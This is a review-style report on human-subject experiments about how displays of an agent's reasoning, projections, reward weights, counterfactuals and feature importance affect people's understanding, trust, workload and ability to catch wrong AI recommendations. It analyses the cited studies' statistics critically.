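An earlier Army experiment found that trust rose only among people who saw reasoning without projections. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) showed three groups of 15 college students a simulated robot moving across a map. The first group saw icons for the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical condition and communications, which turned from green to yellow or red as each got worse. The second also saw zones on the map that could help or harm the robot, such as difficult terrain or areas of possible enemy shelling.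 The third also saw how much of each resource the robot was projected to have left at the end, and which zones were uncertain.

Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after watching the robot. The scores could range from 11 to 77.

| Group | Trust before | Trust after | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 | 38.1 |
| Status and reasoning | 57.2 | 60.7 | 37.2 |
| Status, reasoning, projections and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 | 41.4 |

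Trust changed differently across the groups (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly when compared directly. The third group also began with the highest trust, before the robot had done anything, and ended at almost the same level as the second. These results are not enough to conclude that projections stopped people's trust from growing. On a second questionnaire, also given before and after, the change in trust did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.68). On a third, given only afterwards, the reasoning group again scored highest in most areas, so the result may not be pure chance.

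The students only watched the robot and answered questions about it. They never had to accept or reject a decision, so the experiment can't show whether more trust would have been a good thing. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015), a conference paper on a robot experiment with three similar conditions, reports that people who received more information trusted the robot more. It concludes that such displays are effective for calibrating trust appropriately, but higher trust alone can't establish that.

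On the questions about the robot that every group could answer, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. They differed significantly when the researchers analysed these questions together, but not on any single question. Some other questions depended on the zones. When asked why the robot had lost a resource, the group that saw only its status scored 31%, compared with 86% for the group given its reasoning and 79% for the group that saw everything. The researchers left such questions out of the three-group comparison because the status-only group hadn't had the information it needed.

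Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that performance had improved consistently across their studies as agents became more transparent. Boyce and colleagues' results are less favourable. The agent's reasoning clearly gave people facts they would otherwise have lacked, but its projections and uncertainty brought no detectable further gain.

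### Reasons, ambiguity and complacency

A display can also contain too much reasoning, or the wrong kind. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied complacency, the tendency to go along with an agent without checking it properly. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while an agent sometimes suggested a different route. The shortest message only recommended the change. A longer one added the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the longest also included the time the agent had received that information.

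In the first experiment, people knew about possible hazards on their current route but had no information about the alternative. Those who saw the reason accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. This advantage disappeared when the message also gave the time of the report. According to Bhaskara's account, the displays did not affect how often people rejected good recommendations.

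The longest message added only one short line, so the researchers' own explanation, that the line was ambiguous, seems more likely than Bhaskara's suggestion that too much information may have made people complacent. An operator told that a fog report is an hour old can't tell from the message whether the fog has cleared, and can easily avoid the question by going along with the agent.

People who saw only the reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than people who also saw the time of the report, but trusted the agent less.

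In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The agent's reasoning now had little effect on complacency, and individual differences such as spatial ability seemed to matter more. This makes sense if reasons help partly by telling people things they don't know. Someone who can already compare the hazards on both routes has less need to hear why the agent prefers one.

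### What each extra display adds

In nearly all of these experiments, each display contained everything from the simpler one plus something new. The additions were quite different:

| Task | First display | Second adds | Third adds | Fourth adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing vehicle plans | Plans | Reasoning | Uncertainty | |
| Defending a base | Plans, weights and reasons | Projections | Uncertainty | |
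| Squad robot, 2015 | Status | Helpful and harmful zones | Projections and uncertainty | |
| Squad robot, 2016 | Status | Reasoning | Projections | Uncertainty |
| Routes for soldiers | Coloured routes | Reasoning | Projections | |
| Convoy | Recommendation | Reason | Time of report | |

When people do better with the third display, it could be because of the particular information it adds, because they have more information of any kind, or because the new information helps them interpret what they already had. The 2015 robot study also added projections and uncertainty together, so it can't separate their effects. The base-defence study and the 2016 robot study avoid that problem, but they show only what projections add for people who already have the agent's reasons.

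The model doesn't require displays to add the levels in order. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, which would mean skipping level 2. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this suggestion. A clean test would compare the plan alone, with reasons, with projections, and with both. It would also need a control for length, such as extra facts irrelevant to the decision.

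An air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues (2013), summarised by Chen and colleagues, comes somewhat closer to isolating the effect of projections. Colours and symbols that showed uncertainty about the environment were useful to participants, but adding the aircraft's projected paths did not significantly increase accuracy. Together with the results on choosing vehicle plans, this suggests that showing an agent's uncertainty may sometimes help people more than showing its forecast. But showing uncertainty lowered usability ratings in the base-defence study and did not further improve understanding in the robot study.

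How designers present uncertainty probably matters too. Chen and colleagues recommend graphics or ranges over numerical probabilities, partly because the choice of numbers can change how large a difference seems. An increase in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but the same increase looks much larger when expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. They also recommend describing military outcomes as chances of success instead of chances of failure, since people tend to take more risks when trying to avoid a loss. This may prevent some bad decisions, but it also means the wording of a projection can influence a choice even when the forecast stays the same.

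### Time and workload

Most of these studies found no significant increase in workload when displays showed more information, unlike the tank game, where reward bars increased mental demand. Chen and colleagues had expected extra information to take more effort to read, but thought a display could offset some of that effort by doing calculations for the operator. For example, an operator who sees the expected arrival times doesn't have to work them out from speeds and distances.

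The lack of a significant difference in workload is weak evidence that workload did not increase. In the squad-robot study, for example, a moderate increase could easily have gone unnoticed. Average workload scores were between 37 and 41 out of 100, but individual scores varied so much that, with 15 people in each group, two groups would have had to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant.

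Other studies did find drawbacks to transparency. Chan describes a 2014 experiment by Helldin in which people identified targets with no support, with the agent's decision, or with its decision and reasoning. More transparency improved performance but increased decision time and workload. The fullest display contained far more information than the others, and participants thought more training would have helped them decide better and faster. In another 2014 experiment, by Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, greater transparency about unmanned vehicles reduced both workload and performance.

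Results for time are also mixed. Mercado and colleagues found no difference, and there was none in the first convoy experiment. In the second part of the study on routes for soldiers, people spent longer at each checkpoint when they saw the agent's reasons, but adding projections did not slow them significantly further. In the base-defence experiment, people took longer with the fullest display than with the simplest. Chan warns that people may have been trading speed for accuracy, which would matter to an operator who has only seconds to decide.

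Bhaskara concludes that some transparency seems to improve performance, but that too much may overwhelm the operator. The studies on vehicle plans and the convoy reasonably support the first claim. The workload results fit the second less well, because people who felt overwhelmed should usually have reported it. Ambiguous information, as in the convoy messages, could explain some of the poorer results rather than overload.

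The value of extra information may also depend on how busy people are. Chan describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues (2014) in which information about the context of an agent's decision improved performance only when the task was demanding. That is encouraging for operators under pressure, but the experiment tested only one kind of information in one surveillance task. Chan also notes that research on transparency for unmanned vehicles had concentrated on route planning and navigation, and argues for testing the model on other work, such as identifying targets from sensor data.

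## Experiments that set the formats side by side

Most of the military displays added projections to reasons, so studies of them couldn't isolate the effect of projections. A study of a driving agent partly addresses this by comparing separate groups that saw reward bars, videos of what follows from a choice, both, or neither.

### Reward bars and videos for a driving agent

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used a simulated motorway, much like Septon and colleagues' driving game, where an agent steers a green car through traffic. At each step the agent can speed up, slow down, move left, move right or do nothing. It has no destination and earns points only for how it drives. The researchers trained three agents, each with a different set of points:

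| Points for | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving fast | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Changing lanes | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Being in the right-hand lane | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Crashing | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The bars came from reward decomposition, with one bar for each of the three ways to earn points. To make the videos, a program recorded what happened after a given moment in a drive. It then returned to that moment, forced the agent to take its second-best action once, and let it drive normally for a few steps. Viewers saw the real car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle moving away from it.

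The researchers call these videos counterfactual outcomes, but they count as projected consequences in this report because they vary the agent's action and not its inputs. One video shows the outcome of the chosen action, and the other shows the outcome of the runner-up.

At many moments on a motorway, it hardly matters what a driver does. The program therefore ran 200 drives for each agent and picked four moments where the choice made a large difference, using the formula

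importance = |V(end of the chosen path) − V(end of the alternative path)|

where V is the agent's own estimate of the total reward still to come. If the chosen path ends in a situation worth 20 and the alternative in one worth 14, the importance is 6.

After watching an agent's four moments, participants said which reward in each pair mattered more to the agent, the same task Septon and colleagues had used. The three rewards formed three pairs per agent, giving nine comparisons across the three agents. Each participant's score was the share of comparisons they got right.

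In study 1, each participant saw one format for all three agents. The researchers recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and analysed data from 115 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. In study 2, they analysed data from 49 people who saw a different format for each agent, so they could compare the formats.

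| Average share correct | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's driving, no explanation | 0.31 | not tested |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos of both outcomes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Bars and videos | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination of bars and videos did significantly better than every other format in both studies. Bars and videos did not differ significantly (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064), though bars were slightly ahead both times. With groups of about 30, a small advantage could easily go undetected. The gain from combining the two formats was large. The test statistics for study 1 imply that, counting ties as half, a random person from the combined group would outscore one from the bars group about 76% of the time and one from the video group 81% of the time.

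Study 2 is weaker evidence for this than study 1. Its participants always saw the combination last, so they had already practised on two other agents. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for separate groups of people, although the same people produced all the scores. Study 1 had neither problem and found nearly the same gap.

One reason the combination helps may be that a video often fits more than one motive. A car that moves into the right-hand lane earns points for changing lanes and then for being there, and the bars can separate the two. Amitai and colleagues report the greatest improvement for an agent whose two favourite rewards tended to come together in this way. (They call it agent 1, but they describe it as preferring lane changes first and the right-hand lane second, which matches agent 3 in their table.)

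The combined group also had more to look at, possibly more than just the added videos. According to the paper, the bars group's chart gave the values of the chosen action, while the combined group's chart covered both actions. If the bars group had no bars for the runner-up, some of the gain could have come from comparing two sets of bars. This is plausible because Sukkerd and colleagues found a large benefit from showing a robot's rejected routes.

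The results also depended on which moments people saw. When the researchers picked moments by the difference between the agent's values for its possible actions, the car usually returned to its original path straight after the forced action, so the two videos looked almost identical. They also repeated the study with uninformative moments, drawn at random from ordinary driving. All the formats were useful at the informative moments, and none was significantly better than another, but only the combination was better than guessing at the uninformative ones. People can't learn much about a system's priorities from a projection when both options lead to nearly the same outcome, as with two flats that have similar rents and commutes.

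### What a guesser would have scored

*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), an earlier conference abstract about the same work, mentions that participants could choose one of the two rewards or say the agent was indifferent between them. Random guessing among three answers would average 0.33. People who saw only the summary did no measurably better than that, and people with bars or videos did somewhat better, as the 2024 paper claims. If there had been only two possible answers, guessing would have averaged 0.50, and both the bars group and the videos group would have scored below chance.

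That standard is a little generous. None of the three agents gave equal points to two rewards, so "indifferent" was never correct by the points. Someone who assumed that the agent must prefer one reward and flipped a coin would still have averaged 0.50. People with only one format scored below that, with about four of nine comparisons right, and people with both got almost six. The paper also reports no test comparing bars alone or videos alone with the summary. It is therefore good evidence that the two formats work better together, but much weaker evidence that either one is enough.

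### The combination was the least popular

Of the 49 people in study 2, 28 (57%) ranked the videos first and 26 (53%) ranked the combination last, but the videos had the lowest average score and the combination had the highest.

Ratings from people who had seen only one format were no better a guide to how well they did. In study 1, average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.4 for the summary without any explanation, 5.29 for the combination, 5.06 for the bars and 4.9 for the videos. None of these differences was significant, and even the group that did worst was not dissatisfied. Confidence did not reflect accuracy either. People who saw videos rated their confidence at 4.04 out of 5, and people who saw both formats rated theirs at 4.03, although the second group was right roughly 1.5 times as often.

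Amitai and colleagues suspect that the combination overloaded participants, and quote one who found it too confusing. They suggest revealing the information in stages. Overload is plausible, but they report no workload scale, and elsewhere they take the higher scores as a sign that the load was not excessive. The order of presentation could also explain the result. Participants always saw the combination last, when they may have been tired, and they had just seen each half on its own, which could have made the full version look cluttered. Participants in study 1, who had nothing to compare it with, didn't rate the combination lower than the other formats.

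### What a table of weights would have done

All nine questions in this experiment were about the agents' weights. Anyone who could see the table of points above would have answered them correctly without a bar or a video, but the researchers didn't show it to any group. The experiment measures how well people can work out a system's weights from other kinds of explanation, which is useful to know when a system has no simple weights to display. It can't show whether weights, contributions or projections explain recommendations best.

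Participants also never judged whether an action was right, such as whether agent 2 should have overtaken at a particular moment.

### An admissions algorithm with its workings on display

A test that asks people to predict a system's decisions favors weights less. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used mostly questions of this kind. This is the admissions study that Xuan and colleagues compared their results on importance charts with.

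The algorithm was a linear model that used 15 factors, such as test scores and grades, to sort applicants for a master's programme into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. Two of the researchers classified 100 invented applicants by hand, and the team trained the model on these examples. The team then built four versions of an interface by varying two design choices.

The versions differed in whether they revealed how the algorithm worked, and in whether people could change an applicant's details and watch the decision update or only browse a fixed set of applicants. Those that revealed the algorithm had a bar with one coloured segment for each factor, showing how the weighted factors added up to the applicant's result. The bar also marked the boundaries between the four decisions, so people could see how close an applicant was to a different decision. A control group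 saw only a list of the factors.

The researchers recruited 202 people in August 2018 and analysed data from 199, of whom about 70% knew little or nothing about algorithms. The quiz had 12 questions, some about how the algorithm would classify an applicant and others about which of several changes would help an applicant most. For three questions, the researchers hid the names of the factors so that people couldn't answer from a general belief that, say, higher grades are better.

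These are the group averages that follow from the paper's regression results. Felt understanding and trust are ratings out of 7.

| | Quiz score, out of 12 | Felt understanding | Minutes | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of factors only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Fixed applicants, with the bar | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable applicants | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
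| Adjustable applicants, with the bar | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues report that adjustable details raised the number of correct answers by 2.06 (p < 0.001) and the bar raised it by 1.09 (p < 0.01). Both figures look too high. They fit the group averages only if the baseline combined the control group with the people who browsed fixed applicants without a bar. Comparing only the four interfaces gives increases of about 1.6 for adjustable details and 0.7 for the bar. The first effect is still clear, but the second is only about twice its likely standard error, so the evidence that revealing the workings improved understanding is weaker than the paper suggests.

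People who could change the details also felt they understood the algorithm better than the control group did, by 0.6 to 0.7 points. The bar had no detectable effect on this. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar made the algorithm's complexity visible, so people underestimated how much they had learned, or that it took more mental effort and lowered their confidence. They didn't measure effort, so this remains a guess.

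People who could adjust an applicant's details spent about four minutes longer on the interface and the quiz than people who saw fixed applicants. There was no time limit, so some of their higher score may come from spending longer with the algorithm. It also isn't clear from the paper whether people could keep the interface open during the quiz. If they could, someone with adjustable details could have typed in the applicant from the question and copied the answer, and the score would reflect access to the algorithm more than understanding of it.

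Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and participants' comments help explain why. Some disliked the idea of a machine making the final decision, and some wanted to make their case to a human, objections that even an accurate chart doesn't address. Others distrusted the algorithm because of the hidden names, and one complained that the mystery factors carried a lot of weight. The names were hidden from every group, including the control group, so this can't explain the lack of a difference, though it may have lowered trust overall.

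This is only a rough substitute for a comparison of weights with outcomes. The bar shows contributions, since each segment combines a weight with the applicant's own value. The adjustable version shows counterfactuals, meaning how the algorithm's decision would change if the applicant were different. A projection would show what happens after admission, such as whether the student is likely to finish the degree. The result is better evidence for letting people try out changes than for any of the three formats. It does support the earlier suggestion that sliders would make a list of weights more useful, although these participants adjusted an applicant's details, not the weights.

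### Weights against the other formats

No experiment appears to have given different groups the same recommendation, explained by a table of weights, a contribution chart or a projected consequence, and asked each group whether to accept it. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) described the results on explanations as incomplete and mixed, and noted that studies had used different explanations for different tasks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a larger comparison, tested six kinds of explanation, including feature importance and counterfactuals, on 286 people, but did not test forecasts of what would follow from a choice.

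The closest work is about robots. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, considered robots whose reward is a weighted sum, just like the score for the flats. They planned an experiment on six ways of explaining such a reward:

- the full list of factors and weights
- only some of the factors and their weights
- abstractions, which group several factors into one broader factor with its own weight
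- demonstrations of the best and worst paths the robot could take
- a summary of what the robot does at important moments
- reward bars

The plan therefore included both a weights-only explanation and a form of factor contributions. The demonstrations match projected consequences less closely, because they show what the robot will do and leave people to work out what that means for them.

Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of understanding. Two are about the weights. People either describe in their own words how the robot decides, or pick the factors it uses from a list and give each a weight. The score in both cases is

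items that the person and the robot share ÷ all different items on either list

where an item is a factor or a comparison between the weights of two factors. Suppose the robot weighs distance most, then terrain, then battery use, and a person names distance, terrain and noise in that order. Each list has three factors and three comparisons. The lists share distance, terrain and the fact that distance outweighs terrain. That is three items out of nine, so the score is one third.

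The other two tests measure behaviour. In one, people choose the best of several paths, and in the other they draw the best path themselves. A drawn path's score is its reward divided by the highest possible reward, so a path worth 40 points scores 0.8 when the best is worth 50.

Using both kinds of test matters because a list of weights contains the answers to the first kind. Sanneman and Shah warned that people might understand all the weights and still be unable to use them to make a good plan. They expected explanations based on factors and weights to work best in simple settings, and those based on the robot's behaviour to work best in complex ones.

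*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments that closely match this plan and vary the number of factors in the reward. People understood the reward less well when it had more factors. Direct information about the reward was effective regardless of the number of factors, and abstractions were more effective than the remaining approaches. These results go against the prediction that seeing behaviour would work best in complex settings, at least where the complexity comes from the number of factors. Full or nearly full information was associated with higher workload, while abstractions were associated with lower workload in the most complex settings.

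If the final experiments kept the six formats in the plan, this is the best available evidence that a list of weights can beat reward bars and demonstrations. However, the abstract ranks direct information and abstractions above the rest but doesn't include how reward bars compared with demonstrations. If the tests were also those in the plan, half of them measured knowledge of the weights, which gave an advantage to people who had seen the list. The result would be stronger evidence if those people had also been better at choosing paths.

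Later work suggests that the two kinds of understanding are partly separate. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, analysed four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches a robot's, and found two components, one for factors and weights and one for behaviour. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, gave people simplified explanations that varied in how accurately they preserved the reward. People given more accurate explanations knew the factors better in both tasks, but knew the right behaviour better in only one. The other task used more complicated pictures, which may explain the difference.

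In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people moved a robot through a task by hand to correct the incomplete priorities it had learned. One group had no guidance, one saw the robot's behaviour, and one read an explanation naming the factor that the robot hadn't learned properly. People who read the explanation overwhelmingly said they had emphasised that factor in their demonstrations, while those who had watched the robot often picked the wrong one. The robot's reward improved more with the explanations, although this result also depended on a learning method that allowed for some demonstrations being more reliable than others.

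Average workload was 25.6 with the explanation, 28.3 after watching the robot and 28.1 without guidance, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers had expected the explanation to make the task easier, but everyone had to make the same movements the same number of times.

The explanation in this study named the factor that needed correcting but didn't give its weight. This was more of a hint than a table of weights would have been, since a table would have left people to find the faulty factor themselves. The mistakes of the people who watched the robot are more relevant to the choice of format. They could see what the robot did, but often couldn't tell which of its priorities was to blame. Krarup and colleagues' participants similarly blamed a satellite's delay on the wrong step.

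## Whether people catch a wrong recommendation

Most of the experiments so far tested what people understood about a system or how they rated its explanations. But someone choosing a flat needs to notice if the system has the wrong office address and turn flat A down, without rejecting it for a bad reason when everything is correct. A study can measure this only if some of its recommendations are wrong, and the results depend heavily on whether participants know anything they could use to check the recommendations.

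### Answers that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. In its main example, an AI judges whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI highlights a path, they can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. This check works whether or not the highlighted path reflects how the AI reached its answer.

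Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is quick. Checking a path can prove that the maze has a solution but not that it has none, because a different path may work even if this one hits a wall.

An AI that is less accurate than a person can still be useful if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose an AI finds a valid path through 60% of mazes and a person working alone finds one through 70%. If the person can quickly tell which of the AI's paths are invalid, and solves those mazes at their usual 70% rate, together they solve 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 88%. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

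One review sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which is called complementary performance. This happened in only three of the 24 results where the explanation didn't allow verification, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The apartment-price study with visible coefficients was among the other 21.

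This clean split deserves some suspicion because Fok and Weld presumably knew how each study had turned out when they judged whether its explanations allowed verification. Four of the five successes were question-answering tasks and the other was the maze, so the type of task may have mattered more than the explanation. Of the 21 failures, 17 used feature importance, which includes both weights and contributions. None of the 29 tested a forecast of a choice's consequences.

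A recommendation also differs from a maze because it is easier to refute than to confirm. One better flat proves that flat A isn't the best, but confirming that flat A is the best means checking every other flat. This may be why the rejected routes helped so much in Sukkerd and colleagues' robot study, since a single better route proved the robot wrong.

### When checking is worth the effort

Even a cheap check takes some effort. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, cite evidence that people treat thinking like any other work and prefer to do less of it, even when diagnosing patients. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose maze study is one of Fok and Weld's five successes, explain overreliance as the result of people weighing the costs of checking against the benefits. A simple way to write this idea is that checking is worthwhile when

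p × q × L > c

Here p is how likely the person thinks the recommendation is to be wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose ending up in the wrong flat would be as bad for someone as losing 20 hours, they think there is a 5% chance of a mistake, and a check would reveal half of all mistakes. They should then be willing to spend up to 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 hours checking.

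The formula connects the two accounts, because an explanation that makes an answer easier to verify either raises q or lowers c. An explanation can also do harm by making a recommendation sound convincing, which lowers p, so people check less even though checking is no easier.

When the system has a false fact about a flat, q is zero for a list of weights, because the weights show only the system's priorities. Weights should help most when those priorities are wrong, and when people have clear priorities of their own and can see how each option performs.

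Contributions should mainly make checking easier, by showing people where to look. Someone with time to check only one fact about flat A can sensibly start with the commute, which has the longest bar. This helps little unless the chart also gives the system's figure for the commute.

Projected consequences should vary the most in how well they help people catch a wrong recommendation. Someone who already makes a commute can easily spot a wrong projection about it, but someone new to the city would have to try the journey first. Nobody can check whether a recipe will help them lose weight before they eat the meal.

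### Predicting the system and correcting it

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether an explanation that does well in a study of understanding also does well when people make real decisions. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was wrong about six of the meals.

In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In another, people judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation to help them. In both experiments, one kind of explanation showed four similar meals whose fat content was in the AI's data, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants could check both kinds against the photograph and what they knew about food. On one plate, for example, the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados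 and bacon.

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the similar meals. People who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals. A designer using the ratings from the prediction task would have misjudged which format people preferred when making their own decisions, and one using the ratings from the decision task would have chosen the format that was worse for catching errors.

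The researchers suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the AI. Participants have to read the explanation whether or not they think it is worth the effort, while people making a decision can ignore it. This weakens many of the comparisons in earlier sections, because the admissions quiz, the tank game and the studies of driving agents all asked people to work out how a system behaved. A detailed format may do best on such a test because it contains the most information, but do badly when people only glance at it.

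The experiments show that rankings can fail to carry over, but not how often this happens. They covered one task and two kinds of explanation, neither of which was a list of weights, a contribution chart or a projection, so they don't justify dismissing those comparisons altogether.

The result also doesn't quite fit Fok and Weld's argument. An ingredient list seems very easy to check against a photograph, but people caught more errors with the similar meals. Perhaps comparing pictures made them think about the food itself, while they took the list as a finished answer.

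### Explanations that people barely read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident that people may pay little attention. Their 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI's suggestions were correct for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw how much each factor mattered to the suggestion, shown as highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or text.

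To identify people who weren't taking the study seriously, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of those shown the instruction, 87% didn't follow it. That figure overstates how careless they were, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. The researchers conclude that they had hidden it too well. Still, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 45% of all cases.

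Participants spent about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. This fits the cost-benefit account, since an answer that a person and the AI reach separately is more likely to be right. But nothing prompts people to look again when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but the AI's accuracy was 73%, so they would have done just as well by accepting every suggestion.

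Participants had only the data the AI had, such as grades, course credits and debts, and their own beliefs about why students drop out. A contribution chart gave them no new way to check the AI's answer, but made them more likely to accept it. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were 4.9 times as high with bar charts as without an explanation, and 6.5 times as high with text. Among people without experience of AI, those who read the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. People with experience of AI distinguished better between right and wrong answers, switching 51% and 37% of the time.

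These subgroup figures are only descriptive. The researchers also tested the text and the bar chart in a later round with a different AI. In the earlier round, which included the group without explanations, they picked the AI's suggestions by hand. Some of the extra switching may therefore come from differences in the AI's mistakes.

### Loan decisions when half the predictions are wrong

In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 179 people four loan applications with an AI's predictions. Two of the predictions were wrong, a high share that should make it easier to see whether explanations help people catch errors. Participants decided on each application before and after seeing an explanation, which was either the importance of each factor for that prediction, an if-then rule, or a counterfactual. The researchers told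 some people that the AI was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate, though the model was the same.

These are the average numbers of correct decisions, and of decisions that agreed with the AI, out of four:

| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Correct, before | Correct, after | Agreed, before | Agreed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Importance | 2.14 | 2.21 | 3.17 | 2.90 |
| 96% | Rule | 2.27 | 2.23 | 3.13 | 3.30 |
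| 96% | Counterfactual | 1.70 | 1.85 | 3.59 | 3.41 |
| 63% | Importance | 2.13 | 2.45 | 3.42 | 3.16 |
| 63% | Rule | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.29 | 3.23 |
| 63% | Counterfactual | 2.39 | 2.84 | 3.16 | 3.48 |

Someone who accepted all four predictions, or rejected all four, would get two right. Most groups did only a little better than that, even after reading an explanation.

When Chae and colleagues combined the results for the two levels of stated accuracy, only counterfactuals significantly increased correct decisions, by 0.31 out of four (p = 0.002). Almost all the evidence for this came from people who thought the AI was 63% accurate. Importance charts significantly reduced agreement with the AI, but the increase in correct decisions was not significant (p = 0.096). People were most satisfied with rules, which made no detectable difference to decisions, and least satisfied with counterfactuals.

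The figures for the most successful group can't all be right. Each correct prediction can add at most 2 to the sum of a person's correct decisions and agreements, because accepting it counts as both. Each wrong prediction adds exactly 1, because a person either agrees with it or gets it right. With two correct and two wrong predictions, the sum can't exceed 6, but this group's averages after the explanation, 2.84 and 3.48, add up to 6.32. No other fixed mix of correct and wrong predictions fits the whole table either. There may be a simple reporting error, but until someone finds it, the result is weak evidence for counterfactuals.

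The study also lacked a group that made its decisions twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. Participants also had little information they could use to check the recommendations. The loan outcomes were real, but the researchers had added details such as income and credit score, and had generated half of these values at random. Common sense about who can repay a loan could therefore have misled people.

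The two accuracy labels provide a rough test of the cost-benefit account. People who believe the labels should expect the AI to be wrong in 37% of cases in the 63% group and 4% in the other. Other things being equal, checking is then worth about nine times as much effort in the 63% group. As the account predicts, gains were larger in that group after all three explanation formats. But before the explanations, the two groups agreed with the AI equally often, whereas the 63% group should have agreed less if its label had made people more suspicious.

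### A timetable the system doesn't know about

A recommendation can also be wrong for someone because the system lacks a fact that the person knows. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, studied this problem in three experiments with about 100 participants each. Participants played careers advisers helping students who had been turned down for an internship. A model had scored each student on four skills, and participants chose up to four courses to raise those skills before the student reapplied.

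Participants had to find a plan that would succeed in as few semesters as possible, because the students were struggling to pay rent. The model had no data on when each course was offered, but participants could see the timetable. The explanations were always accurate. When the timetable clashed with the explanation, following the explanation directly took three semesters, although a two-semester plan existed.

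One format, called reason codes, was a ranked list of the three skills with the largest weights, which is close to a weights-only explanation without the numbers. The counterfactual described an improved set of skills that would have been accepted. The second experiment compared the list with bars showing the weights by length, and the third compared the list with two counterfactuals.

| Experiment | Explanation | Plans accepted | Semesters, no clash | Semesters, clash |
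|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 2 | Ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 2 | Bars | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 3 | Ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |

The semester figures are averages for accepted plans, which all took either two or three semesters. So when the timetable clashed with the counterfactual, about nine in ten accepted plans took three semesters, compared with about half when people had the ranked list. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely, even though they knew about the students' rent and had the timetable in front of them.

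Copying the counterfactual would always have led to acceptance, but only 78.5% of the plans succeeded because people sometimes replaced it with a plan of their own that failed. Seeing one successful plan did little to help them find another. The ranked list led to about as many acceptances, even though it contained no complete plan.

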